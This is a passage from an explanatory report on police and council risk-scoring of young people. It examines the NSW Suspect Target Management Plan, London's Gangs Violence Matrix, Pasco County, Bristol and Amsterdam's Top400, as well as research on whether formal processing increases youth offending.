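Each young person had a written plan of action. Officers could choose from 24 supportive measures, such as referral to a youth programme, and 93 measures meant to disrupt offending. The policy favoured support and required a written reason for using a disruptive measure. But 84% of the young people had at least one disruptive measure in their plan, and the Commission could not find the required reasons. For 13 of the young people, the stated objective included charging them or locking them up if the offending continued.

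The watchdog then compared these plans with the police's records of what officers had done.

| Action | Written plans that listed it | Young people who experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 35 | 84 |
| Home visit under the plan | 14 | 104 |
| Bail check | 82 | 81 |
| At least one supportive action | 78 | 52 |

An internal police audit of 210 young people found home visits in 59% of plans, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 14 for home visits. Both reviews found that officers made visits nobody had approved. The patrol officers who carried out most of the contacts usually couldn't see the plan.

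Officers searched the 84 young people 457 times and found nothing illegal in 415 of those searches (91%). Fifteen of the young people accounted for 60% of the searches. Officers in New South Wales can search someone who isn't under arrest only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the person is carrying something such as a weapon, drugs or stolen goods. The Commission read 62 search reports and judged that 24 were unlikely to meet this test. In ten cases, officers seemed to have relied heavily on the young person's place on the plan when deciding to stop them. In one report, the officer wrote little more than that a youth had walked away from police and was a target.

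Police objected that the watchdog hadn't looked at officers' notebooks or body-camera footage of these searches. The watchdog replied that police held that material and could have produced it. The finding is about what officers wrote down, so it does not prove that 24 searches were illegal. However, the police's own audit found that 61% of the reports on officers' use of their powers lacked enough information to justify that use.

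The home visits had an even weaker legal basis. No law gave police the power to make a "plan check". An officer may walk up to a front door to speak to someone, as any visitor may, but must leave when the occupier says so. Police visited one young person's home 103 times in six months. They went to a 17-year-old boy's care home 65 times in about four months, including 44 times after nine at night. On one day they came at 00:40, 10:00, 21:26 and 22:05. His written plan included a fitness programme and help from school liaison officers, but police had no record of providing either.

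Some police visits made the situation worse. At one house, an early-morning check ended with the arrest of the boy's mother, who had no criminal record, for pushing an officer. In another case, Legal Aid lawyers wrote to withdraw consent for visits to a 15-year-old Aboriginal boy's home, but officers visited four more times. In body-camera footage, a family told an officer that this was the third police visit in an hour, and he apologised and said he hadn't known.

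Officers also made 1,703 bail checks. They arrested 23 young people 54 times for technical breaches, such as missing a curfew, that involved no new offence. One was a 14-year-old Aboriginal girl who was out when police came. Her mother said she had gone to buy food. Officers found the girl at home two days later, arrested her anyway and took her to a juvenile detention centre. Another was a boy with a brain injury who could not properly understand his bail conditions, as his mother had explained to police. They arrested him ten times in a year.

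Police kept a separate case file on each target but recorded only 117 of the 457 searches in those files. The watchdog found the other 340 in the force's main database. Supervisors who read only the case file at the three-monthly review would have missed three-quarters of the searches. Some reviewers wrote that the strategies had worked because the young person was now in custody. Police kept 55 young people on the plan after a review and changed the approach for only 12 of them.

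### Whether the plan reduced crime

These files could not show what the young people would have done without the plan. In 2018 an assistant commissioner told the state parliament that police had never evaluated whether the plan worked, though local commands reported that it did. The watchdog's interim recommendations included a proper evaluation of the plan's effect on children.

In October 2020, the state's crime statistics bureau published *An evaluation of the Suspect Target Management Plan* (Yeong, 2020), which concluded that the plan reduced crime, mostly through deterrence, and that the benefit was larger for juveniles than for adults. This first version found no discernible effect on juveniles' risk of imprisonment and a smaller increase in that risk for Aboriginal people than for others. The revised version of February 2021 reported a significant increase in the risk for juveniles,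 though a smaller one than for adults, and a larger increase for Aboriginal people. It still reported a fall in crime, but described the plan more cautiously as "associated with" less crime.

Watson, an outside critic, argued that the study's methods were too weak to allow any reasonable assessment of the plan's results. BOCSAR's *Response to comments on 'An evaluation of the Suspect Target Management Plan'* (2021) answered this and two other critiques, and again described the reductions as large and statistically significant.

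The main difficulty is that police tend to choose people after a burst of offending. Some of them would have offended less afterwards anyway, so a useless plan can look effective. But officers who constantly search and visit someone should also catch more of that person's offences, and this opposite bias makes a fall in recorded crime harder to dismiss. The evaluation is evidence that the plan may have prevented some crime, and critics who say nobody evaluated it are wrong. But it can't show which measures helped, and the visits after midnight were unnecessary if a fitness programme and a caseworker produced the benefit.

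### The police's defence and the end of the plan

Police leaders argued that the plan protected the public and interrupted offending early. A parliamentary committee agreed in 2018 that it was an important safety tool and should stay. Police pointed out that the score did not use a person's race, and they attributed the overrepresentation of Aboriginal people to poverty, poor housing and other disadvantages that bring people into contact with police. They also complained that the watchdog had consulted a narrow group of critics, had not spoken to victims of crime, and had not considered how ending the plan would affect crime.

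The watchdog hadn't interviewed the young people either, and relied on lawyers to convey their views. It replied that its job was to examine how police had treated the targets, and that police records were enough for that. This seems right for the searches and visits, because a fall in burglaries wouldn't make a night-time visit lawful if it had no lawful purpose. But this focus means the inquiry can't settle whether some form of targeting would be worth having.

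By June 2023 police had reduced the number of young people on the plan to 40. In July they introduced a revised version that gave their specialist youth command a larger role in approving and reviewing cases. On 3 October they told the watchdog that they had stopped using the plan on under-18s and would end it for adults that December. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre's *Ending the Suspect Target Management Plan* (2024) attributes the plan's end to the watchdog's findings and an eight-year campaign by the Youth Justice Coalition, which the centre helped lead.

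The Commission considered that the plan had amounted to "agency maladministration", a legal category covering practices that are, or may be, unreasonable, unjust, oppressive or improperly discriminatory. It made no formal finding because police had already stopped using the plan. When the Commission reported, police were still developing a replacement and had agreed to take the Commission's observations into account.

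### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

In 2012, the year after riots in London, the Metropolitan Police introduced the Gangs Violence Matrix, a list of suspected gang members. Officers could add a person if more than one source linked them to a gang. An automated score based on records and intelligence about violence then placed each person in a red, amber or green band.

The list held 3,806 people in October 2017, and about 40% of them had no recorded involvement in violent crime, according to figures the Commission took second-hand from a report for the campaign group StopWatch. Amnesty International investigated the list in 2018 and reported that 78% of the people on it were Black and about 15% were children, the youngest aged 12.

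The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, examined the list and issued an enforcement notice in November 2018 after finding serious breaches of data protection law. The list did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders, and some boroughs kept informal lists of people the force had already removed. Police also shared the data widely with other bodies without adequate safeguards. In one case, a council worker in Newham emailed 44 recipients an unredacted version with the details of about 200 people, and photographs of it later reached gang members on Snapchat. Some people on the list became victims of violence that year, though the regulator could not say whether the leak caused it.

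A review for the Mayor of London, published a month later, was more favourable. It found that people offended less, and were less often victims of violence, after police added them to the list. This finding has the same timing problem as the Australian evaluation, because police tend to add people when the violence around them is at its worst.

In November 2022 the force settled a legal challenge that the campaign group Liberty had brought for the musician Awate Suleiman and the organisation UNJUST. It accepted that it had operated the list unlawfully and breached the right to private life, and it removed more than a thousand people it rated low risk. It closed the list in February 2024 and replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment, which ranks people by the violence they are thought to have committed instead of by gang membership. This removes one vague test, but the ranking still relies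 on police records and intelligence.

### How much of the harm came from the score

The documented problems differed between the two schemes, partly because each watchdog had a different remit. In New South Wales, most of the documented harm happened on doorsteps and at railway stations. In London, the regulator was mainly concerned with the data: who was on the list, how long they stayed there and who else could see their names. A data protection regulator doesn't audit searches, so the absence of search figures from its findings doesn't mean that Londoners on the list were treated any better.

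In both places, many people stayed on the list although the available measures gave little reason to keep them there. Almost a third of the Australian scores were below the police's own cut-off, and London eventually removed over a thousand people it considered low risk. A strict threshold would have kept many of them off the list. The harm to these young people came from officers' freedom to list anyone they chose and leave them there, which a better formula would not have changed.

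The strongest evidence that the police response mattered more than the score comes from comparing officers within the Australian plan. Young people managed by youth-trained officers had an average of 2 searches and 3 home visits, compared with 5 searches and 16 visits for those managed by general duties officers. The first group had only about ten young people, and they may have been easier cases, although one was a 15-year-old Aboriginal boy with a history of robbery and vehicle theft who had already been in custody. His officers worked with his school counsellor and cultural mentor, drew him into a fitness programme, and used none of the disruptive measures in his plan. They suspended his case after three months without an offence, and police had no further concerns about him over the next nine months. One good outcome is little evidence of what works, and the Commission remarked that the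 boy could have had the same help without being on the plan.

The score itself still did some harm by inflating the records of young people who had faced several charges over one incident, or charges that a court later threw out, which brought more of them to officers' attention. Searches led to new police reports, which the index could count, so the plan may also have contributed to the kind of feedback loop described earlier, although the watchdog couldn't establish how far this happened. Correcting the arithmetic would have made the shortlist fairer, but officers could still have searched a boy because he was on it.

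## What journalists, lawsuits and records requests uncovered

The New South Wales files became public because a watchdog could order police to produce them. Reporters, lawyers and campaigners can't do that, so they rely on freedom of information requests, court documents and people willing to talk. Most of what the public knows about three schemes in Pasco County (Florida), Bristol and Amsterdam came from these sources. All three schemes used information about children from schools, welfare agencies or family services as well as crime records. In Pasco and Bristol, the schemes could identify children whom police had never suspected of anything.

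### Pasco County's list of schoolchildren

The sheriff's office in Pasco County ran two schemes that people easily confuse. One targeted "prolific offenders", whom the office expected to commit more crimes because of their criminal histories and associates. The other listed schoolchildren. The Tampa Bay Times exposed the first in September 2020 and the second later that year, drawing on the office's 82-page intelligence manual.

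The school list combined three sets of records. The school district's Early Warning System supplied grades, attendance and behaviour. A state child welfare database supplied histories of abuse and violence at home. Florida opens that database to police so that they can investigate abuse and find missing children. The sheriff's own files covered running away, breaking curfew, drugs and alcohol, custody disputes, and who was friends with whom. A computer system used these records to rate each child in 16 categories as on track, at risk, off track or critical.

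A child could count as at risk for getting a single D grade or missing three days of school in a quarter. Children also counted as at risk if they had seen violence at home, suffered abuse or neglect, or had a parent in prison, though they couldn't control any of these. The manual stated that most police departments can't tell which children have "low intelligence" or come from "broken homes", but that "fortunately" the office that wrote it could.

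The list held 420 children from schools with more than 30,000 pupils, or about 1.4%. Many more than 420 must have had a D or missed three days of school, so the office evidently used some stricter test. Outsiders can't calculate the list's precision without knowing that test and how many of the 420 later offended.

The office defended its criteria with a 2015 study, which found that young people who had experienced several childhood traumas were more likely than others to become serious, violent offenders. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose own research the manual cites, called the link between trauma and crime "extremely weak" and expected that the vast majority of the children would never get into serious trouble. These claims can both be true, because if a trauma doubled a 1% risk, 98 of every 100 traumatised children would still not become serious offenders. The school data were also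 a problem because Black pupils and pupils with disabilities in Pasco were twice as likely as others to be suspended or referred to law enforcement.

According to the sheriff's office, only a juvenile intelligence analyst and the deputies stationed in schools could see the list. The district paid $2.3 million a year for 32 of those deputies. The office didn't tell the children or their parents about the list. The schools superintendent, Kurt Browning, and the principals of two high schools hadn't known that the office was using school data to identify possible future criminals. Browning told the newspaper he wasn't concerned, because the agreement with the sheriff required the data to be used for official law enforcement purposes and he assumed it was.

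The office said it used the list only to offer "mentorship" and "resources", such as fishing trips and clothes for children in need. It objected to the description of the children as potential criminals, saying the list also identified those at risk of truancy, self-harm, substance abuse or becoming victims of crime. But the manual doesn't mention those other risks, and five passages in it describe finding children who are likely to become criminals. The office couldn't produce any written instructions for deputies to read the list differently.

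Other documents suggest that the deputies did more than mentor. The manual encouraged them to use their relationships with pupils to find "the seeds of criminal activity". One deputy's annual review praised him for filing nearly two dozen interview reports after dealing with at-risk children. In the summer of 2011, school deputies made hundreds of visits to the homes of children the office considered at risk. They offered support, but they also asked about local crimes and arrested children who had broken curfew or probation.

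We can't infer from the 2011 visits how deputies treated the 420 children on the list in 2020. The office refused to release the names, and a child who doesn't know about the list can't say whether it changed how a deputy behaved. After the newspaper began asking questions, the office started drafting a policy for at-risk pupils that put more emphasis on support.

### The lawsuit over "prolific offenders"

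The federal lawsuit that the sheriff settled in December 2024 challenged the "prolific offender" programme, not the school list. About one in ten of the programme's targets were teenagers. Former deputies told the Tampa Bay Times that their superiors had ordered them to visit targets' homes repeatedly and look for reasons to write tickets or make arrests.

The Institute for Justice, an American non-profit law firm, represented the plaintiffs. Its account, *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), describes deputies looking for overgrown grass, missing house numbers, unvaccinated pets and heavily tinted car windows. A deputy told one plaintiff on camera that she was getting citations because her son was on the list. Another video shows deputies going round the back of a house late at night and knocking on a window to hand the occupant a code citation.

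The lawyers also obtained internal messages. "The goal is to get them to move away or go to prison," one deputy wrote. Another deputy, who handled code enforcement, said his main achievement of the year was helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses, and his supervisor praised him for it. This evidence suggests that the problem went beyond a few officers misunderstanding a policy.

In the settlement, the sheriff admitted that the checks had violated the plaintiffs' rights under the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments. Deputies had violated the Fourth by going beyond walking up to a door and knocking, which any member of the public may do. They had also interfered with the plaintiffs' family relationships, violating the First, and with their liberty without due process, violating the Fourteenth. The sheriff agreed to pay $105,000 and never to revive the programme, and the court kept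 the power to enforce the agreement.

The Institute for Justice is a partisan source because it brought the case, but the sheriff had fought the lawsuit for more than three years and had good reason not to make these admissions. The admissions cover only what deputies did at the plaintiffs' homes, which is narrower than some of the publicity suggests. Because the parties settled just before trial, no judge decided whether police may score people at all. The settlement also didn't address the use of grades and abuse histories to list schoolchildren.

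### Bristol's scores for exploitation

Bristol's scheme had a more sympathetic starting point. Gary Davies, a former police chief superintendent who led a city council team supporting children and families, argued that services noticed families in crisis but missed those heading towards one. A school might know that a child's absences were rising, while the police knew that the child had just witnessed domestic abuse for the first time. The child might get help only if services put the two facts together.

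In 2015, council and police staff moved into a police station and formed a joint team, Insight Bristol, to combine such records. Their Think Family Database launched in 2016 and now covers around 475,000 current and former residents, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (June 2026). The database has held police intelligence, mental health records, and data on housing status, teenage pregnancies and enrolment on parenting courses. The team didn't ask for consent, relying instead on laws that let public bodies share data to protect children. The council only later offered an opt-out, in its tax letters.

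Social workers can look up a child's records in the database without using any prediction. A police data scientist also used these records to build two models, one for child sexual exploitation and one, from 2019, for child criminal exploitation (such as gangs using children to carry drugs). The models scored children's risk of being exploited, so a high score marked a child as a possible victim. But police could see the results too, and an exploited child may also be committing offences.

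For the first model, the charity Barnardo's supplied anonymised data on about 1,000 children known to have suffered sexual abuse, and the software looked for children who resembled them. Going missing, persistent absence from school, mental health concerns and being officially classed as a child "in need" all raised the score. The software also checked whether a child had links to known or likely victims or perpetrators. The criminal exploitation model used rent arrears, housing support and free school meals. As far as The Bristol Cable could establish, neither model used gender or ethnicity, but researchers at Cardiff University had warned in 2018 that variables like those the models did use can stand in for poverty.

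A model trained on known victims may overlook the kinds of victims services tend to miss, because it learns only what already recognised victims look like. One Bristol worker described this happening with girls caught up in criminal exploitation: "they don't come up, we don't talk about them cause they don't fit". The remark is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove that training caused the gap.

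Social workers used the scores to decide which children to prioritise, and police used the models to look for potential perpetrators. Safeguarding leads in schools could see the scores through an app. A child's score could therefore reach people who did not understand how the software worked, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

### How the Bristol models failed

The fullest account is *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, an investigation by Wilding and Burgess for Liberty Investigates and WIRED that used hundreds of pages of released documents. Davies recalled that at first the models mostly gave staff information they already had, because most of the highest-scoring children already had social workers. This suggests that the scores identified children with serious problems but added little to the caseload list.

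The scores then got worse. The force wanted to use one method to profile children across all five council areas it covers. When talks with the other councils about sharing data stalled, it stopped using Bristol's data as well, so that every area would be treated alike. That left police records, which covered victims and perpetrators of crime but not the school and family information that the model had relied on and that was supposed to make the scores useful.

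Staff noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results. One wrote that people who had been victims of sexual offences in the past month were scoring below people who had committed burglaries. Another used to email colleagues to check the details of a list of 30 names, but gradually stopped because it took so long. Some said they wouldn't mention a score in a meeting because they couldn't be sure it was right.

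Bristol and Somerset councils commissioned an independent review from the non-profit Social Finance, partly because Somerset was planning a similar system. The 2023 report was fairly positive about the database, which child protection staff found useful and which could lead to "timelier responses". But it called the risk models the "weakest element" of the project. The reviewers wanted to test the models but couldn't because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables.

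By June 2023 the council had stopped using both models, which its staff had described as "not fit for operational use". Responses to records requests suggest that neither the council nor the police kept any record of why the models were withdrawn. A family that wanted to know whether a score had affected a decision about their child would have neither the formula nor an explanation of its withdrawal.

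In its defence, the council says analytics never replaced professional judgement. Davies went further and said staff hadn't relied on the scores because they neither understood nor valued them. This may well be true of many staff, and it would have limited the damage from wrong scores. But it would also mean the models did little good, and somebody still spent hours checking those 30 names. Debbie Watson, a professor at the University of Bristol who has studied the project since 2022, thinks the scores seriously affected some young people. With so few records, both views are hard to test.

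The Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, called the findings "deeply concerning" and asked for national standards and independent oversight. Bristol still scores children, but only to predict who will be out of education, work and training after leaving school. That outcome is far more common than serious violence, and the likely response is careers advice, so the arguments against the exploitation models don't automatically apply.

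### Avon and Somerset's police models

Avon and Somerset Police built at least 23 models, most of them unrelated to safeguarding children. Some predicted who would commit burglary, miss a court date, go missing or suffer domestic abuse. The force's Offender Management App was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people. At an event in early 2022, one of its data scientists described putting everything in a big bucket and getting out "a lovely risk score for everybody".

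The force gave WIRED more than 36,000 measurements of how well 13 models predicted, taken repeatedly from 2017 to 2024. WIRED passed them to Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. Eticas concluded that most of the models had low precision and that several measures fluctuated in ways unusual for well-run software. The burglary model's precision was below 10% for more than three years, meaning that over nine in ten of its flags were wrong.

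Low precision is normal for rare outcomes and isn't by itself a reason to reject a model, since much depends on what officers do with a flag. The force said officers had done nothing with this model's flags because it had never deployed the model. The performance data had accumulated because an automated audit kept running on an old file that nobody had deleted.

If that is right, the burglary model harmed no one, and repeated tests on an unchanging file are weak evidence of how it would have performed in use. The force said it had also left some of its other models unused, so the 13 sets of figures can't all describe predictions that reached officers, and an outsider can't easily tell which ones do.

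The Offender Management App was in use, and its latest figures, from July 2025, are rather better. About three in four people it flagged went on to offend, but it flagged only one in three of those who offended, a false negative rate of about 67%. The app seems to score people whom police have recently linked to an offence, and reoffending is common, so the high precision is less impressive than it looks. John Pegram, a police accountability campaigner with an old assault conviction, learned that he had a profile but no score because police hadn't linked him to an offence for two years. The force would not even confirm that he was in the app until he hired solicitors.

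The force tested for racial bias by comparing the average scores of white people and people of colour, and found no significant difference. As the Catalan data showed, similar averages are weak evidence against bias. Eticas called the lack of more detailed testing "a significant omission". The force said on its website that a dedicated ethics group reviewed every project, but the group had never met. According to the force, this was because no model had presented a potential ethical issue, though it is unclear who would have identified one.

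Wilding and Burgess disclose that Liberty, the campaign group that owns Liberty Investigates, is supporting Pegram's legal challenge. This is a possible source of bias, but the most damaging material comes from the force's own figures and a review that the councils paid for.

### Amsterdam's Top400

Amsterdam's scheme grew out of the Top600, a list of adults and young people with serious records that the city created in 2011 after a run of violent robberies. The programme combined fast punishment for repeat offenders with help to leave crime. Politicians thought it was working and in 2014 wanted to expand it to a Top1000, but officials replied that there weren't enough such offenders to fill even the existing list. In 2015 the city instead created a second list for people aged roughly 12 to 23 who might become serious offenders. It set the number at 400 based on its budget and staffing.

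These details come from *Top400* (2022), in which the researcher Fieke Jansen analysed more than 4,000 pages that the Public Interest Litigation Project (PILP), a Dutch legal group, obtained through a records request. To design the criteria, the city asked each district to name its ten worst troublemakers. Analysts searched police and care records for what these young people had in common, and combined the results with criminological research. The resulting profile partly predicts who will commit crime and partly describes whom local officials found a nuisance.

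Analysts selected people for the Top400 mostly by counting arrests and signs of concern. They matched lists of arrests against signs such as truancy, supervision by youth services, three changes of primary school, or an arrest between the ages of 12 and 14. Involvement in domestic violence also counted, even as a victim or witness. Critics said that the list criminalised ordinary teenage behaviour. Mayor Femke Halsema rejected this in a letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Recente media-aandacht voor de Top400-aanpak* (2022), writing that nobody could get on the list without at least two arrests and three signs of concern.

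The rules changed more than that suggests. The table compares the mayor's version with the earlier ones in Jansen's study and a later one in *Person-centred approach*, an official Dutch listing in the Algorithm Register. "High-impact crime" covers offences such as robbery, burglary and serious violence.

| Version | Arrests needed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 trial | One | Selection by the ProKid+ algorithm |
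| 2021, first route | One for high-impact crime in five years | Three of seven signs of concern |
| 2021, second route | One in five years | Other police contact, including by people close to them |
| Mayor's letter, 2022 | Two, at least one for high-impact crime | Three signs of concern |
| Register, 2025 | One for high-impact crime in five years, or two arrests in two years | Three of seven signs of concern |

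Halsema was right that a child could not be put on the list just for being a victim of domestic violence, but this could count as one of the three signs. She had better evidence on who was listed in 2022. When they were added, 88% already had a court-imposed measure such as probation, and police had arrested 70% for a high-impact crime within the past year. Jansen's documents end in 2019, so by the time of the argument the list may have held mostly young people in serious trouble, even if the earlier rules had let in milder cases.

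### Life on the list

Each young person got a "director", a professional who drew up a plan and coordinated up to about 40 agencies. The plan could include help with debts, school, work or psychiatric treatment, and sometimes money for food, clothes or a gym. The director could also ask street coaches, who patrol for youth nuisance, to watch a boy, report whom he was with or enforce a curfew. Schools had to report absences, and some worried that this would damage pupils' trust in teachers.

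Young people stayed on the Top400 for at least two years. After that, they could leave if police hadn't suspected them of a crime for 12 months, while two suspected offences could add another year. Leaving therefore depended partly on how closely police were watching them. One director noted that officers constantly asked a boy for his ID in the street. Another said that police saw these young people as "the Top400" even when stopping them over a missing bicycle light. These remarks suggest the feedback loop described earlier, but nobody counted the stops.

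In 2017 there was money for 400 people but only about 200 on the list, and a council member asked whether officials could loosen the criteria. The city then considered new criteria that would cover members of youth groups and more antisocial behaviour. The list never reached 400. Halsema denied that political pressure had loosened the rules, and argued that the list would have been full if the city had relaxed them. That is a fair reply to the claim that officials would have listed anyone, but the emails show them looking for ways to fill empty places.

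The inclusion of siblings was the most disputed part. PILP says in a shorter overview, *Top 400*, that the scheme included younger siblings who didn't meet the criteria. But the Dutch justice minister told parliament that siblings were listed only if they met the criteria themselves, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2022).

The two accounts seem to use "included" differently. One of the scheme's three official aims was to prevent siblings from drifting into crime. Jansen describes an arrangement in which the public health service screened siblings up to the age of eight and another team took over until they were 18. Monitoring reports, in this account, counted these children separately from the people on the list. So a child with no record could attract official attention because of an older brother without formally being on the Top400. Halsema pointed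 to research suggesting that tailored help for young children with behavioural problems can work, but this supports helping children who have such problems, not using a brother's arrests to find them.

### The 125 chosen by ProKid+

In July 2016 the city tried a different way of choosing people for the Top400, using ProKid+, an algorithm Dutch police had developed to estimate whether someone aged 12 to 18 would commit at least one robbery. It used incidents in which the young person was a suspect, incidents at their home address, and information about people they had offended with. It had fixed rules and didn't learn from new data. The trial added 125 people to the Top400. If all of them were still on the list in 2017, when it had about 200 names, more than half of those names had come from the algorithm.

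Police must also have arrested each of these 125 children as a suspect at least once in the previous five years, according to a note by Jansen. Campaigners have sometimes described the children as selected without any suspicion of crime, and Jansen added the note after the city objected. Officials also checked every case by hand. But some of the children had no serious offence on record, and the officials running the scheme soon had doubts. In a June 2017 memo, they wrote that the young people's behaviour was not always bad enough to justify such an intensive approach, including police attention.

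The city said it dropped ProKid+ because the weighting was too technical for families to follow. It did not cite inaccuracy, and a 2016 study at Nijmegen had found convincing evidence that ProKid+ predicted offending. The validated score had still picked out young people for whom the response was too heavy, which a test of its predictions could not have revealed.

Halsema wrote that the city had explained the selection to families in letters and at parents' meetings. But staff who spoke to parents were told in an internal briefing not to mention ProKid, the likelihood of offending or the algorithm's predictive value, which made it hard for parents who didn't already know about the algorithm to dispute its result.

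The city used ProKid+ to select young people only once, but kept the 125 on the list for the full two years. This probably explains why Bits of Freedom's *Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026) says that an algorithm selected young people "for two years". The difference matters for judging the city's conduct, but officials' loss of confidence in the method made no practical difference to a boy on the list.

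### The campaign for redress

The Public Interest Litigation Project requested the records in January 2020 and had to start court proceedings to get all the documents. In November 2022, Jansen's analysis came out alongside *Mothers*, a documentary by Nirit Peled about families on the list. A coalition that included Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, then prepared to sue the city.

The coalition wanted the city to end covert observation by street coaches and the broad sharing of information with schools, compensate the people the algorithm had selected, and publicly admit that the practice was unethical. City officials agreed to stop the covert observation and limit what schools had to share, and a settlement looked close. Halsema then refused to approve it, saying the city had done nothing unlawful.

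The concessions weakened the campaigners' legal case. The algorithm was long gone and the policies on coaches and schools had been rewritten, so their lawyers thought they would probably lose, and a defeat might have encouraged other cities. Many of those affected were also reluctant to appear in public, since they were now adults and wanted to put the list behind them. The campaigners didn't sue, and the 125 got no compensation.

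Families couldn't appeal against a listing because the city didn't treat it as a formal decision. They could ask the city to erase their data and object if it refused, but by December 2022 no such objection had succeeded.

### What replaced the list

The Top400 was given a gentler name, Veilig Alternatief ("Safe Alternative"), and *Algorithmic Injustice* (Anastasio, 2024) treats the two as the same scheme. In 2023 the Dutch justice ministry's research centre compared 206 people on the older Top600 list with similar people who were not on it. The centre found no sign that the approach reduced reoffending, and the comparison group did slightly better, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie WODC onderzoek Top600* (2023).

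NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025) slightly overstates this by presenting it as a finding that the approach was not preventing crime. The researchers could find good matches for only about a third of the list, and they thought some subgroups might have benefited. They also didn't study the Top400 or siblings. But after more than a decade, the city had no solid evidence that its model for the youth list worked.

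Gemeente Amstelveen's *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025), a letter from a neighbouring council, describes how the region planned to replace both lists with a single method in 2026. Police, district offices and care providers would nominate people, and a joint assessment would determine whether each one needed a director. Agencies would review cases regularly instead of waiting two years. The plan drops the aim concerning siblings because that aim had led outsiders to think whole families were involved in crime. Directors can still offer relatives help in consultation with parents.

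Regular reviews would have got some of the ProKid+ group off the list sooner. Letting agencies nominate people is a riskier change. Fixed criteria can be crude, but a family can check them, and officers in New South Wales used their discretion to put low scorers on a target list. The plan tries to guard against this with objective entry criteria, privacy audits and an independent committee to examine people's rights. The risk depends largely on whether those checks work.

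### How far disclosure can go

Documents that officials never expected to publish are good evidence of how a scheme worked, because they were not written to win over the public. The Amsterdam briefing and the Pasco emails contradict what the authorities said in public. Missing documents can also be informative. The loss of the Bristol code shows that neither body could explain a score it had shown to schools.

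These sources can't show how often the schemes harmed or helped young people. Reporters looked into these places because someone had complained or a document looked alarming, and a city with a well-run scheme is unlikely to face a court case over its records. Even within Pasco, the plaintiffs' experiences don't show how deputies treated the average person on the list. Young people whom a scheme helped also have little reason to contact a reporter or a lawyer. Halsema mentioned parents who said the Top400 had helped them, and there is no more reason to ignore them than to ignore the mothers in the documentary, but a handful of accounts on either side can't establish what proportion of people were helped or harmed.

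It is also hard to know what would have happened to these young people without the lists or scores. Most of those on the Top400 already had dealings with police and youth services, and many of the high scorers in Bristol already had social workers. A boy stopped every week might have been stopped nearly as often without the list. The Dutch study of the Top600 had a comparison group, but its subjects were more serious offenders.

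Academic research on scoring in children's social care has done little to fill these gaps. For *Beware the algorithm*, Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026) searched 5,393 records and found 37 eligible empirical studies. Most of the models lacked transparency, and the studies gave little information about how developers had built them or how often they were wrong. The studies rarely examined bias or what a false positive does to a family, even though researchers in many of them anticipated using the tools on a much larger scale.

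## Whether police contact and labels increase offending

The New South Wales and Amsterdam files show how officials treated the young people on their lists, but not whether that treatment changed the young people's behaviour. Police hope that extra attention will deter young people from crime. But labelling theory, a long-standing idea in criminology, predicts that treating someone as an offender can lead to more offending, or at least to more trouble with the authorities.

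A label could increase a boy's offending if police and teachers treat him as a delinquent until he sees himself as one. It could also weaken his ties to school and work. *Crossroads in juvenile justice* (Cauffman, Beardslee and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which teenagers who had been arrested or taken to court were more likely to drop out of school. In another study it cites, people arrested as teenagers earned less 18 years later, but the difference was no longer significant after allowing for education, which suggests that lost schooling was part of the reason. Police may also watch a labelled boy more closely. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg (2010), in *Formal System Processing of Juveniles*, point out that officers may now arrest him for misconduct they used to ignore.

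If police watch a boy more closely, they may arrest him more often even if his behaviour hasn't changed, so arrest figures alone can't show that a label caused crime. Asking young people what they have done avoids this problem, although some forget or lie. Researchers also have to account for the fact that police don't choose people at random. If the boys they arrest were already likely to offend more than their classmates, those boys will probably offend more afterwards even if the arrest had no effect.

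### Formal processing and diversion

The best way to rule out such differences is to let chance decide who goes to court. Petrosino and colleagues reviewed 29 trials in which researchers assigned 7,304 young people to formal processing (taking the case through the juvenile court) or to diversion, either at random or by a similar method such as taking every other case. Some of the diverted young people got a service such as family counselling, while officials simply released others. All but two of the trials were American, and three-quarters dated from before 1990.

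The table gives the average effects in standard deviations so that trials that measured different things can be combined. A positive number means more offending after formal processing.

| Outcome | Trials | Average effect | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new official record, first follow-up | 27 | 0.11 | −0.02 to 0.24 |
| Any new official record, longest follow-up | 27 | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.27 |
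| Number of recorded offences | 7 | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.41 |
| Seriousness of recorded offences | 9 | 0.14 | −0.05 to 0.33 |
| Self-reported offending | 5 | 0.15 | −0.10 to 0.40 |

An effect of 0.15 is small. It means that if 40% of diverted young people got a new record, about 47% of those sent to court would too. All five averages point towards harm, but three of their margins of error include zero.

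Only the last row avoids official records. Petrosino and colleagues take it as a sign that formal processing led to more crime and not just more detection, but five trials with such a wide margin are weak support for that conclusion. Four of the five did point to more offending. The exception, a trial of a "teen court", lost many participants after random assignment, so the review left it out of a separate check. Combining the other four gives an effect of about 0.27, with a margin of 0.11 to 0.43. This is better evidence of a change in behaviour than the review's own average, though four trials are still very few.

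In one of the two Australian trials, fewer of the young people sent to court had a new official record, but their own accounts suggested more offending.

The randomized comparisons also don't show that the label caused the harm. Young people who were formally processed did worse than those diverted to a service by 0.16 standard deviations, but worse than those simply released by only 0.04, and neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison with release tests labelling more directly because the released group got no help. Much of diversion's advantage may therefore come from the service.

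The average also depends heavily on one team. Researchers at Michigan State University, who had developed their own diversion programme, ran 12 of the 27 trials with usable data on new records. Their trials averaged 0.20, compared with 0.03 for the rest. In the six trials reported since 1990, young people sent to court did very slightly better, but this reversed when the reviewers dropped two trials with serious flaws.

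In the three trials limited to first-time offenders, formal processing appeared to reduce reoffending by 0.31 standard deviations, though the margin of error includes a small increase. Processing increased reoffending most, by about 0.3 standard deviations, in trials where more than a third of the young people already had a record. Labelling theory would more naturally predict greater harm to first-time offenders, since a first court case creates the label.

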